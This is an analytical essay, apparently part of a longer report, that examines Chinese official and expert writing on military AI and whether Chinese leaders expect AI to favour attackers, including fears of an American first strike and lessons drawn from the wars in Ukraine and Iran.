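Like Hegseth, China's leaders have told their armed forces to adopt AI. They have published far less than American leaders about how they plan to use it, so most of the evidence comes from articles by officers, defense engineers and professors. Some of these writers expect AI to give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and some fear that it will help the United States destroy China's nuclear weapons. Arguments that attack in general is becoming cheaper than defense are much harder to find.

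### Intelligentized warfare in official documents

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are modernizing in three overlapping phases. Mechanization supplies tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them through networks so that commanders can strike precisely and use space, computer networks and the radio spectrum. The last phase is "intelligentization," which *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) defines broadly as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defense. The PLA expects intelligentized warfare to follow.

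Xi Jinping made the idea official in October 2017, when he told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. The government's 2019 defense white paper described war as moving toward informatized forms, with intelligentized war only beginning to appear. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, covered intelligentization systematically, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 directed the PLA to pursue all three phases together. At the 2022 congress, Xi called for a powerful strategic deterrence system, a larger share of new kinds of forces, faster development of unmanned intelligent forces and better coordination of information networks.

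A congress report sets policy for the Party and the army. A textbook shows what the PLA teaches its officers, but it isn't an order to buy or deploy anything. The guideline that tells the PLA what kind of war to prepare for still calls for winning informatized wars. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a paper from Taiwan's defense research institute, expected that the PLA might one day change this to winning intelligentized wars. According to Bresnick, the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and the definitions remain deliberately vague.

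Xi doesn't compare attack with defense in his instructions, and a country that only wanted to keep what it had could adopt his whole 2022 list. Unmanned forces could protect a coast as well as land on an island. Strategic deterrence, the first item, rests mainly on nuclear weapons and is meant to discourage others from attacking China.

### "Overtaking on the curve"

Chinese officials and analysts talk of "overtaking on the curve" when they think a new technology will make older strengths count for less. The phrase compares this to a slower car that can't pass a faster one on a straight road but gets a chance on a bend, where the leader has to brake. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" of this kind.

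The phrase is still in use. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, a survey of the Chinese debate, writes that the PLA expects AI to let it overtake the United States once AI is part of its operations and strategy. Yuan bases this partly on a March 2026 paper from RAND, an American research organization, whose title calls integration the key to the PLA's intelligentization goals.

The slogan "overtaking on the curve" combines two of the four claims that people make about AI and war: that AI will decide which side is stronger, and that adopting it quickly brings a lead. The metaphor is about China's position relative to the United States. China would have the same reason to overtake if it wanted only to defend its own coast, so the slogan is not evidence that Chinese leaders expect attack to become easier.

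The slogan is also hard to reconcile with the belief in a first-mover advantage, although Yuan mentions both together. If being first brings a lasting lead, a country that is behind should stay behind. It can overtake only if a lead in the old technology is worth little in the new one, and only before another country builds a lead in the new one. Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defense University, made roughly this argument in 2016. Hu thought that a country could catch up in mechanization by replacing its equipment, and in informatization with time and scale, but that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, because war might not leave it enough time.

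Most of the specialist literature is less confident than the slogan. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025) studied 140 Chinese articles and found that the writers admired American AI and wanted to catch up with it, not overtake it. One engineer at a state electronics company warned that countries that fall behind end up controlled by others. That fear of weakness would make sense whether AI helped attackers or defenders.

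Some Chinese writers expect AI to help weak countries beat strong ones, which is different from expecting it to favor attackers, because the weaker side in a war is often the defender. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) cites several Chinese articles claiming that cheap robots and better software could "even the odds" against a more powerful enemy, and suggests that the writers may have had the defeat of the US military in mind. It also points out that, by the same reasoning, weaker militaries could use autonomous weapons to defend themselves better against China. A PLA officer who accepts this reasoning should therefore expect AI to help Taiwan resist China as well as to help China fight the United States.

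### What the military writers expect in battle

Four studies cover much of what Chinese specialists wrote about military AI up to 2022. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, of the American research organization CNA, read articles from newspapers and websites affiliated with the Party, the government or the PLA. Zeng's and Bresnick's studies used academic and professional journals, as did *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), an earlier review by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research center where Bresnick works.

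| Study | Articles | Years of publication | Finding most relevant to attack and defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 | 2017–2020 | Some writers expect AI to make first strikes easier |
| CSET, 2020 | 58 | 2016–2020 | AI will improve detection and strikes, and will undermine stability |
| Bresnick | 130, of which 59 discuss obstacles | 2020–2022 | Many writers doubt the PLA's data, networks and AI systems |
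| Zeng | 140 | 1988–2022 | China is behind the United States and must catch up |

The writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expect AI to speed up every step of the OODA loop, the military term for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Some predict that decisions will take milliseconds. The side with better algorithms would make sense of a confusing battle sooner and could strike before its enemy reacted.

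Some of the writers conclude from this that AI favors striking first. One calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war and expects intelligentized warfare to strengthen it. Another imagines autonomous weapons hidden across a wide area, perhaps on the seabed, waiting for the order to launch a surprise attack. Pollpeter and Kerrigan call this a "first mover advantage," which here means an advantage from firing first.

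This is the clearest statement of a first-strike advantage in either country's record so far, and it comes mostly from publications with official ties. But the evidence is limited, since Pollpeter and Kerrigan's passage on first strikes cites only four of the 52 articles. Defenders could also benefit from striking first, because weapons hidden on the seabed could sink either a landing force or a fleet coming to an island's rescue.

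An article by Tao Liang in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's central school for officials, comes closer to claiming that attack is getting cheaper. Tao predicted that swarms of thousands of cheap unmanned machines could exhaust an enemy's expensive defenses. This compares the costs of attack and defense, as the offense-defense balance requires. In a war over Taiwan, however, the PLA may most want to exhaust the defenses of American warships coming to help, and Taiwan could send swarms against Chinese warships. Tao also expected swarms to wear one another down in wars of attrition, which suggests that conquest would not be easy. Other writers in the sample disagreed with Tao about numbers and thought that AI would let smaller units do the work of large ones.

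Some writers also expect robots to make war more likely by reducing the deaths and expense it involves. Like the American worry about "riskless warfare," this prediction is more about governments' willingness to fight than about how hard it is to overcome a defense. Others in the sample predict that AI weapons will be so destructive that states will agree to limit them, as they have with nuclear weapons.

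### How far these authors speak for the leadership

Most of these authors don't have the authority to order that forces be built or used. Three-quarters of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample came from organizations affiliated with the PLA, including its official newspaper, but even that newspaper prints competing opinions. Of the 59 articles that Bresnick read most closely, people affiliated with the PLA wrote 20, researchers and engineers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Bresnick doesn't claim that these authors have influence within the PLA, and notes that even officers may not know about its latest systems or be free to discuss them.

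The articles are useful mainly because Chinese specialists wrote them for one another, so they had less reason to posture for foreigners. CSET began reading this literature because critics could dismiss leaders' public statements as empty talk. The specialists have their own reasons to exaggerate, though. Someone who studies military AI for a living is unlikely to write that it doesn't matter, and an engineer may stress American progress to win funding. Censorship and self-censorship also remove some criticism of the PLA, so the published doubts probably understate the private ones.

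Zeng's and Bresnick's samples may also overlap, because both searched China's largest academic database. None of the four samples extends beyond 2022, when AI was far less capable than it is now, so a writer who dismissed an AI commander as fantasy in 2021 could have changed his mind since.

All four studies found great interest in AI and anxiety about the American lead, and their agreement across different samples is some evidence that these attitudes are common. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no such agreement among the 52 articles they studied about how AI would change war, and they concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official position.

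### Chinese scholars on the offense-defense balance

The most direct Chinese discussion is by Guo Cuiping and Liu Meijun of Shanxi University's school of politics and public administration. They state in the subtitle of *Intelligent Game* (2024) that military AI is reshaping the offense-defense balance of modern war, and they start from the same Western theory as Jervis's successors.

They argue that AI changes the ability to attack and to defend by making forces more capable, influencing strategy and how armies organize themselves, changing how troops fight and how commanders direct them, and improving logistics and other support. Among the great powers, they say, relative strength in military AI shifts far more than relative strength in conventional forces, because a country can improve its software much faster than it can build up those forces. So the strong and the weak change places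 more often, and the offense-defense balance becomes less stable.

Guo and Liu write that AI gives states more chances to upset the balance and to go beyond the traditional limits of attack and defense, but they do not say which side will gain the advantage. An unstable balance does not necessarily favor attack. For example, an attacker might have to spend three times as much as the defender in one year, only 0.9 times as much in the next, and three times as much again in the third, after the defender has updated its own systems. Defense has the advantage in two of the three years, but in the second year the defender has reason to be afraid and the attacker has reason to hurry. Guo and Liu's description fits an example like this better than it fits a lasting advantage for attackers.

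Their argument also conflates the offense-defense balance with the balance of power. A weaker side can become the stronger one even if the cost of attacking relative to defending stays the same. Their conclusion about instability holds for that cost ratio only if one side can improve its attacks before the other improves its defenses.

Tong and Huang (2024), two engineers at a research institute in Chongqing, treat attack and defense more evenly. In *Offensive and Defensive Operations and Future Trends of Intelligent Warfare*, they pair "intelligent attack" with "intelligent defense," look for a balance between them, and recommend that China build both. Their article appeared in a defense technology journal, so it is a little closer to the PLA than Guo and Liu's, but Tong and Huang are still specialists who advise on equipment and don't choose strategy.

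Jia and Wang (2020) take an openly reassuring view in *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance*, which examines how AI would affect individual weapons, the networks that connect them, and the speed of decisions. They expect unmanned weapons to become cheaper and networks to become less centralized, which would help forces survive an attack. They conclude that AI would strengthen the great powers' ability to deter conventional attack, leave nuclear deterrence intact, and help preserve a fragile balance between them. Jia and Wang accept nearly everything the enthusiasts say about speed and effectiveness, but they reach a calmer conclusion because they also consider how AI helps the side under attack.

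### Fear of an American first strike

Chinese scholars write most confidently about offense when the attacker is the United States. In *The Impact of U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that American AI threatens China's second-strike capability, the nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Both work in Shanghai, one at a university of political science and law and the other at Fudan University.

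They write that AI could help American bombers and missiles get past Chinese defenses, and could help locate Chinese missile bases and submarines by sorting through images and sensor data. It could also help American missile defenses detect and track missiles China fires in retaliation. They conclude that the offense-defense balance may tilt toward the United States, which would give Washington more reason to strike first in a crisis.

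Suppose China has 100 missiles. An American strike finds and destroys 50, and missile defenses stop 10 of the rest, so 40 get through. If AI helps the strike destroy 80 and helps the defenses stop 15 of the remaining 20, only 5 get through. Each improvement makes the other more valuable, because defenses that 50 missiles would overwhelm may be able to handle 20.

Ding and Jiang describe a first-strike advantage for the United States rather than an advantage for attackers in general. They count better American missile defense as part of the shift, although shooting down missiles is defensive on its own. They also don't think AI helps only attackers, since they recommend that China use it for early warning and command. That would give Chinese leaders more time to decide and make a mistaken launch less likely. They also hope that better theory will let the PLA use this period of change to overtake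 its rivals.

The Chinese experts in CSET's 2020 review also worried that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defenses, expose Chinese command systems and leave China less time to respond to an attack. They most often mentioned an American anti-ship missile that uses AI, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and programs that help commanders make decisions. The worry about air defenses is close to a belief in offensive advantage, because it compares an attack with the defense against it. But it applies to American attacks on China, and the experts could hold it while expecting Chinese AI to have much less effect on American defenses.

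Yuan finds similar fears in more recent writing, but also a good deal of confidence. Chinese analysts think that changing the offense-defense balance is among the most destabilizing things AI could do to nuclear deterrence. But they generally expect deterrence to remain stable, because nuclear powers protect their weapons with hardened shelters, concealment and spares. Many expect AI to matter more for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. Chinese scholars' fears do not establish whether anyone could actually find China's nuclear forces.

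The Chinese government has also issued warnings. In October 2025 its delegation told a United Nations committee that military AI posed "huge risks" and called for restraint, and a government white paper the following month insisted that humans keep control of weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements are the most authoritative Chinese evidence on instability, but they concern loss of control and harm to civilians more than the ease of attack. They also serve diplomatic purposes. China has declined to join several international declarations on military AI, and some analysts think it wants to avoid limiting its options.

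### Doubts about the PLA's own AI

Specialists who fear American AI often doubt China's. Those in Bresnick's sample generally think AI offers a chance to catch up with or surpass the United States, but many worry that the PLA is behind. They doubt that it can secure its networks, keep communications working in an intense war or build AI that commanders can trust. They also see problems with its sensors and with how it collects and manages data, sets standards and tests equipment. CSET's earlier review found that too few personnel had the technical knowledge and that data and computing power were scarce. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve* reports that most Chinese analysts seem to think the PLA is far from using AI in revolutionary ways.

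Some of the doubts are about AI in general. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite writers who warn that AI depends on electricity, networks and command centers, all of which an enemy can attack. False or corrupted data can mislead it, and a system that plays the board game Go well may fail when an enemy does something new. An attacker's system could fail to recognize a defense, and a defender's could miss a disguised attack. These weaknesses are a reason to expect less from AI on both sides, but they don't show which side would suffer more.

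A few Chinese authors criticize the enthusiasm directly. Zeng quotes Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforms driven by imagination and a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Few other articles in the sample contain similar warnings. Koichiro Takagi, an officer in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, has also argued that the PLA overestimates AI.

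Parts of the literature support Takagi. One article in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample repeats a story that the US military made Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007 with a brain-control weapon. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections. It compared their worries to American fears of a Cold War "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

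PLA planners could overestimate AI without overestimating the advantage of attacking. They may be too confident about striking first if they exaggerate what Chinese AI can do, or too afraid of being struck if they exaggerate what American AI can do. The same planners could make both errors, though the published evidence is better for the second. Some predictions that looked inflated in 2022 may look less so now because AI has improved so quickly, but better software doesn't solve the PLA's problems with sensors, training or wartime communications.

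### Active defense

Beijing describes its official strategy, active defense, as defensive in its aims: China will not attack unless attacked, but will certainly strike back. Once a conflict begins, however, the strategy allows for extensive attacks. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, citing the Pentagon, write that it has a strong offensive component that includes first strikes and possibly preemption, and they think it could encourage the PLA to use AI for such attacks.

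Active defense is weak evidence about whether Chinese leaders expect AI to favor attackers. A government can call its aims defensive and still believe that attack works better, so the policy doesn't show that they consider defense easier. Its offensive component doesn't show a belief that AI favors attack either, because the PLA valued seizing the initiative long before it took an interest in AI. Writers who praise first strikes by intelligent weapons may be applying an old preference to a new technology. They also seem to have thought little about the risks. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion in the articles of how a first strike could escalate a war, although other PLA writing emphasizes stability.

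### What the PLA asks to buy

One way to check these writings is to look at what the PLA tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, in which military offices describe what they want and invite companies and laboratories to offer it.

Yuan, drawing on that study, describes PLA efforts to obtain software to help commanders make decisions, systems that collect and display data, and algorithms that predict what will happen across a wide area. The PLA also wants AI to select targets in the air, at sea and in space, to track moving targets, and to support both attack and defense in cybersecurity and electronic warfare. Many of these efforts are meant to close gaps with the US military.

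The PLA's requests match the articles' emphasis on speed and information. They give less support to the more extravagant predictions, such as that machines will replace commanders. They also suggest that the PLA takes its specialists' complaints about data and sensors seriously, because it is asking for help with many of the same problems.

Like American purchases, the requests don't show whether the buyer thinks AI favors attack or defense, since a system that follows ships is useful for both. More suggestively, Yuan cites analysts who report that Beijing has placed sensors in the oceans and in space and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world. Tracking them would be a step toward Jervis's most dangerous world. But China would want to follow submarines that threaten its own ships even if it had no interest in striking first.

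The PLA also may not have received everything it requested, and the public requests leave out secret programs. Yuan judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly. He bases this partly on another CSET study, which covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years.

### How the Chinese evidence compares with the American

Strong evidence shows that Chinese leaders expect AI to transform war and want to adopt it fast. Xi has said so at two Party congresses, the same view appears in the five-year plan, and the PLA is spending accordingly. American leaders believe much the same, though Hegseth wants to extend a lead and Chinese writers mostly want to catch up.

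There is moderate evidence that some PLA-affiliated writers think AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, and that Chinese civilian scholars fear that AI will make an American strike easier. American officials have not expressed either belief as clearly, although some people OpenAI interviewed came close to the first when they worried about shorter decision times. An obvious source of the Chinese fear is that better surveillance threatens China's nuclear force more than the American one, because China's force is still much smaller, though growing.

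The evidence that Chinese leaders think AI favors attackers in general is weak, and somewhat harder to judge than the American evidence. Guo and Liu discuss the balance between offense and defense more directly than any American official has, but they are university scholars, and they expect the balance to become unstable rather than to favor offense. The four studies of Chinese writing include no poll question comparable to the American survey's on cyberspace. They also include no statement by a senior Chinese commander comparable to Paparo's remarks on defending the first island chain, so it is unknown whether the people who would order a landing on Taiwan expect AI to make it easier.

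## How these expectations form

Few of the people who would order a war over Taiwan have said in public whether they expect AI to make attacking easier. Research on how officials judge new weapons can suggest what they are likely to expect. Most of the influences that researchers have identified make people too optimistic about a technology, whether it helps attackers or defenders, and only a few make attack look easy. Some, such as sales talk, overconfidence in automated advice and suspicion of the other country's plans, already affect how people see AI. For others, including the military preference for attack, the evidence comes from older weapons.

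### Why armed forces may prefer attack

In 1984 three American political scientists published explanations of why armies often plan to attack. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* that military organizations prefer attacking because they dislike uncertainty. An attacker chooses the time and place and can fight the battle it has rehearsed, while a defender has to respond to the attacker's plan. Attacking also tends to require larger and more complex forces, which bring officers bigger budgets and make it harder for civilians to interfere.

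Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera studied the European armies of 1914, which had planned to win quickly by attacking. Snyder argued that officers came to think an attack was possible because their plans made it necessary. Van Evera argued that armies also spread their faith in attack to politicians and the public.

Governments can override this preference. In Posen's cases from between the world wars, France relied on fortifications, and British civilians pushed the Royal Air Force, which preferred bombers, to invest in fighters for air defense. Posen found that civilians tend to intervene like this when they feel threatened.

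Applying these arguments to AI is an inference. The nearest recent evidence concerns cyberattacks rather than AI. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) cites a study by Demarest, Jost and Schub that attributes the armed forces' optimism about using cyberattacks to coerce other states more to their culture than to their expertise.

Officers' expectations also depend on what their forces are currently preparing to do. American commanders in the Pacific are planning to stop a landing on Taiwan, so an officer who wants money for drones can argue that drones will help the defender, as Admiral Paparo has. PLA officers have to plan for an attack on the island, so if the old pattern holds, they are more likely than American officers to overrate attack.

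### How budgets reward confident claims

Competition for money encourages a more general optimism. Lin, a research scholar at Stanford University, points out that a weapons program canceled early can't prove its worth, so its manager has little reason to be candid about problems. Researchers use the term "strategic misrepresentation" for deliberately distorting forecasts to win approval or funding. Rivalry between the services adds to the pressure, as does the American military's "can-do" ethos, in which doubts about a project can look like a lack of commitment.

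One of Lin's many examples is the Navy's rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force. Officials and contractors called it revolutionary, but the Navy canceled it in 2021, after spending 15 years and about $500 million on it, because the barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly and ships couldn't supply enough power.

Several of Lin's other examples are defensive weapons. In 1966 the secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved every major problem with the Nike-X missile defense system. A later version opened at a single site in 1975 and closed within months. In the 1980s Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that a shield against Soviet missiles was "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions." The government spent tens of billions of dollars on the program and never deployed a weapon. The Pentagon also abandoned an aircraft-mounted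 laser meant to shoot down missiles. Claiming that a program will work helps it get funded, and people who run air defense programs have as much reason to make that claim as those who run missile programs.

What officials say about the enemy when they argue for budgets could affect beliefs about attack. In *Beyond the Hype*, a Texas National Security Review interview, the weapons researcher Cameron Tracy describes how defense officials ask Congress for money by warning that adversaries are about to leap ahead. An official seeking funds for a defense has an incentive to describe the enemy's attack as very hard to stop today and quite easy to stop once Congress pays. Legislators who remember only the first claim will think that attack has the advantage. Tracy adds that forecasters seldom answer for their mistakes, because by the time a war proves them wrong, everyone has turned to other subjects.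 Some of the people who, a few years ago, expected blockchain to transform arms control now make predictions about AI.

General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, compared the current changes in technology to the nuclear arms race. Lin finds it hard to tell whether such confident statements about AI reflect sober analysis or bureaucratic positioning.

### Bias toward a technology and bias toward attack

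Officials can also be sincerely mistaken. Under the planning fallacy, people estimate a project's cost and schedule from the best case and ignore how similar projects turned out. Under confirmation bias, they look for evidence that supports their view and dismiss the rest. Under motivated reasoning, they demand stronger evidence for claims they dislike than for claims they like.

Lin describes an experimental target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. An advocate of the program could call that an unusual case.

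Most of Lin's examples of these biases are hypothetical, however, so the evidence that they have distorted decisions about AI is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The target-recognition test is also about five years old. Lin accepts the rule that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and an official who remembers only AI's early failures may now underrate it.

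None of these biases by itself leads officials to expect that AI will favor attackers. Suppose again that a defender spends 100 on a province and an attacker needs 300 to take it. If officials expect AI to cut everyone's costs by 60 percent, the defense would cost 40 and the attack 120, so the ratio of attack to defense costs would stay at 3. The ratio falls only if they expect AI to cut the attacker's costs by a larger percentage than the defender's. With cuts of 60 percent for the attacker and 20 percent for the defender, the attack would cost 120 and the defense 80, a ratio of 1.5.

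The "fallacy of the last move," an error Lin describes, could create such a difference. It is the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage, as if the enemy would never respond. In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called missiles with several independently aimed warheads the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon built its own, on heavier missiles that could carry more warheads. The error leads people to overestimate the attacker's advantage when the new weapon is offensive, and the defender's when it is a missile shield, which an attacker can counter with decoys or more missiles.

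### Horowitz's life cycle

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes that errors about a technology change direction as it matures. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. The model has three periods:

- In the automation bias period, people think a technology works better than it does, and they accept a machine's judgment when they should rely on their own.
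- In the trust gap period, early failures have made people wary, and they think it works worse than it does.
- In the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

Horowitz cites experimental evidence of automation bias. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't point out and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. In 2003, operators of American Patriot air defense missiles trusted the system's identification of friend and foe too much, and friendly forces died as a result. As examples of trust gaps, Horowitz cites Union generals who were slow to adopt repeating rifles in the American Civil War, and a survey in which soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft even when drones had identical capabilities.

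Some of the evidence comes from a study of national security decisions, in which Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it. But the curve linking the three periods is notional. Horowitz built it for nuclear forces, where there is still too little evidence to test it, and he acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype.

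The model doesn't predict whether leaders will overrate attack or defense, since that depends on which uses of AI they misjudge. Horowitz warns that militaries may take more chances in a crisis if they overrate what AI surveillance lets them see, a mistake that favors attack. A government that overrates AI in missile defense will feel safer than it is, and one that underrates it will feel more exposed.

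A government could also trust a rival's AI more than its own, as many Chinese specialists seem to. They see their own side's failures firsthand but know American AI mostly through announcements and published research.

### How Ukraine changed the talk about new weapons

War can correct mistaken expectations. In *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, Tracy (2026) compared what officials, analysts and scholars, mostly in NATO countries, said about four Russian weapons before and after Russia first used them in Ukraine.

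| Weapon | Early talk | Experience in Ukraine | Later talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kinzhal missile** | Revolutionary and impossible to stop | About a quarter of attempted interceptions succeeded | A missile much like others |
| **Tsirkon missile** | More capable than the Kinzhal | Ukraine reportedly intercepted just over a third by the end of 2024 | Not as good as its reputation |
| **Oreshnik missile** | Little expectation, then alarm at its first use | Reports of limited damage | Old technology in a new form |
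| **UMPK glide bomb** | Primitive and a sign of desperation | Ukraine had little success in stopping it | Very effective, but not revolutionary |

Opinion about all four moved toward the middle, whether people had expected too much, too little or nothing in particular. Tracy found that the possibility of defense was a recurring theme. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told senators that there was no defense against hypersonic weapons, which fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. In May 2023 Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal with a Patriot interceptor of a type first deployed in the late 1990s, and the head of the US Missile Defense Agency later told Congress that defense against hypersonic weapons was feasible. Opinion of the glide bomb rose instead, because Ukraine could rarely stop it.

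People can keep believing a theory for a while by explaining away evidence against it. After Ukraine intercepted the Kinzhal missile, many commentators decided that it had never been a true hypersonic weapon, and they kept their high expectations of the Tsirkon until Russia used that missile too.

The study is encouraging because it suggests that evidence about defenses can change beliefs quickly. But it examines how people talked, and people can call a weapon normal while attackers still have the advantage. About three-quarters of the attempts to intercept Kinzhals failed, for example. We also can't learn much about AI from any of the four weapons. Tracy expects armed forces to absorb AI into existing ways of fighting too, and cites scholars who doubt that it can replace commanders, but this prediction goes beyond the cases in the study.

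American and Chinese forces also have no war against each other to learn from, so they have to learn from other people's wars. What they learn depends on which part of a war they study. In Ukraine, for example, drones over the front made it harder to mass troops and attack, according to CNAS (2024), an American think tank.

### Two readings of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, and AI helped American forces find targets faster. Within hours, Iranian missiles and drones struck American bases in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates and a naval headquarters in Bahrain, according to Fulcrum's *US war against Iran gives Beijing an intelligence dividend*. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) also reports strikes in Saudi Arabia, and hits on radars, satellite communications and aircraft.

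The strikes destroyed things at a distance, which is different from taking and holding territory. Much of Iran's success came from using cheap weapons in quantity rather than from AI. An observer could still conclude from the strikes that attack now works for both rich and poor countries.

Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) treats the war as a warning that American surface ships and bases abroad are no longer safe from attack. It argues that China and Russia have far better arsenals than Iran's, and that the United States must quickly disperse and harden its bases. On this view, attack has become easier, at least against large fixed bases, but defenders can partly offset this.

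The fighting between the United States and Iran also left some Chinese observers worried about defense. *US experience fighting Iran offers lessons for China, experts say* (Lendon, Zhuang and Chang, 2026) reports that Fu Qianshao, a retired colonel in the PLA's air force, said China must find the weaknesses in its own defenses and protect its airfields and ports better. Fu had noticed that Iran got past American interceptors and that the United States mixed stealth aircraft with cheaper bombs.

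PLA researchers have been careful about how much credit to give AI. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that Kuang Lasheng, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, argues that the American systems worked because the United States had spent years recruiting informants, collecting signals, mapping routines and rehearsing. He adds that even the best algorithm is of little use with bad or outdated information. His argument could still support a belief in striking first, because an attacker who chooses the date can finish these preparations beforehand, and some of the information will go out of date once the war starts and the targets move.

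Wikistrat (2026), a consultancy, surveyed ten specialists on China and the PLA in April. They thought the AI-supported targeting and the speed at which the United States used up its munitions had both impressed Chinese military analysts. Nearly all said the war had not made a Chinese move on Taiwan more likely. By July, RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) suggested that Beijing might feel more confident about taking a firm stance because the war had exposed the limits of American power and alliances, not because attack had become easy.

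American and Chinese readings of the war overlap, since people in both countries worry about their own defenses. Americans see the hits on the bases mainly as a problem to fix, while the PLA can also use them to learn about its main opponent. Fulcrum compares Iran's opening salvo to one that the PLA's missile force has spent a decade preparing.

The war is less encouraging for an invader of Taiwan. In The Star's *How lessons from Iran war could shape mainland China's calculus on Taiwan* (2026), an American analyst says China can't take the island with drones and would still have to ship troops across the strait and resupply them. Each of those ships would cost far more than the drones that could sink it, according to the CNN report in which Fu appears, carried by the local American broadcaster KRDO. PLA officers could therefore conclude that attacking American bases has become easier but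 landing on Taiwan harder.

These readings come mostly from researchers, retired officers and journalists. The PLA's official press account published its own five lessons in March, but those reported in Torre News' *China lists five lessons from US-Israeli war on Iran* (2026) are political warnings against internal betrayal, "blind faith in peace" and relying on outside powers.

### What each capital assumes about the other

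Officials also form expectations by watching their rival and guessing at what they can't see. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that around 2020, serious defense officials in both Washington and Beijing were nearly convinced that the other side was putting AI in control of nuclear launches, or close to it, even though AI was then widely understood to be unreliable. Edelman thinks they combined the worst features of the technology with the worst instincts they could plausibly attribute to their adversary.

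This suspicion is direct evidence about AI, though it rests on one expert's recollection. It was more a fear of recklessness than a belief that attacking is easy, since a machine that launches by mistake is dangerous even if wars are hard to win. The suspicion also eased without a war to test it. Experts from the two countries kept talking unofficially when formal contacts had stopped, and careful diplomacy followed, leading to Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The statement didn't prove what either country had built, but Edelman credits the process with dispelling some of the worst myths.

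Governments can also wrongly assume that a rival will build what they would build. In the interview, Tracy describes how American engineers in the early 1960s designed decoys to get missile warheads past Soviet defenses, assuming that those defenses would resemble the American system, which intercepted warheads just before they landed. In 1964 the Soviets paraded an interceptor that worked above the atmosphere and carried a much larger nuclear warhead. The decoys were too small for Soviet radar to notice and so close together that one explosion could destroy them all. AI makes such assumptions harder to check, because governments can't display software in a parade as the Soviets displayed their interceptor.

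China is especially likely to judge AI by what the United States does with it. Zeng found that Chinese writers treat American AI as the standard to catch up with. China also judged earlier military technology by how the United States used it. Kumar (2026) writes in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* that Beijing learned from the 1991 Gulf War that its equipment was obsolete, and that the Iraq War pushed it toward joint operations and the command reforms of 2015 and 2016.

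Exaggerated claims could therefore spread between the two countries. An American official might oversell a program to Congress, a Chinese engineer might cite that program to ask for funds, and another American official might cite the engineer as proof of a Chinese threat. The claims would look like separate evidence, though all began with one budget request. This example is hypothetical, but CSET found that Chinese experts sometimes relied on outdated projections of American AI.

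### Companies and advisers with a stake

Some of the people who tell officials what AI can do also sell it. Lin describes new defense companies that invest their own money in drones and software and promise to improve them within weeks. These companies cite Ukraine as proof that cheap, quickly updated systems will dominate future wars. Critics reply that Ukraine's successes also depended on Western intelligence, steady supplies and skilled operators, which a start-up can't easily provide.

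Makers of general-purpose AI have a different interest. Ryan Hass of Brookings writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often describes AI as a race with China when seeking incentives or exemptions from regulation. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also accepted the idea of a race and used it to justify limiting exports to China. Sullivan had no product to sell, so commercial interest can't be the only reason the idea spread.

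Most of this advocacy encourages a belief in an adoption lead, but some of it concerns attack. The same Brookings collection quotes a strategy paper by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They warn that AI could help terrorists carry out large attacks that only states could manage before. Like the survey respondents' fears about biological weapons, their warning is about small groups attacking societies, not one army attacking another.

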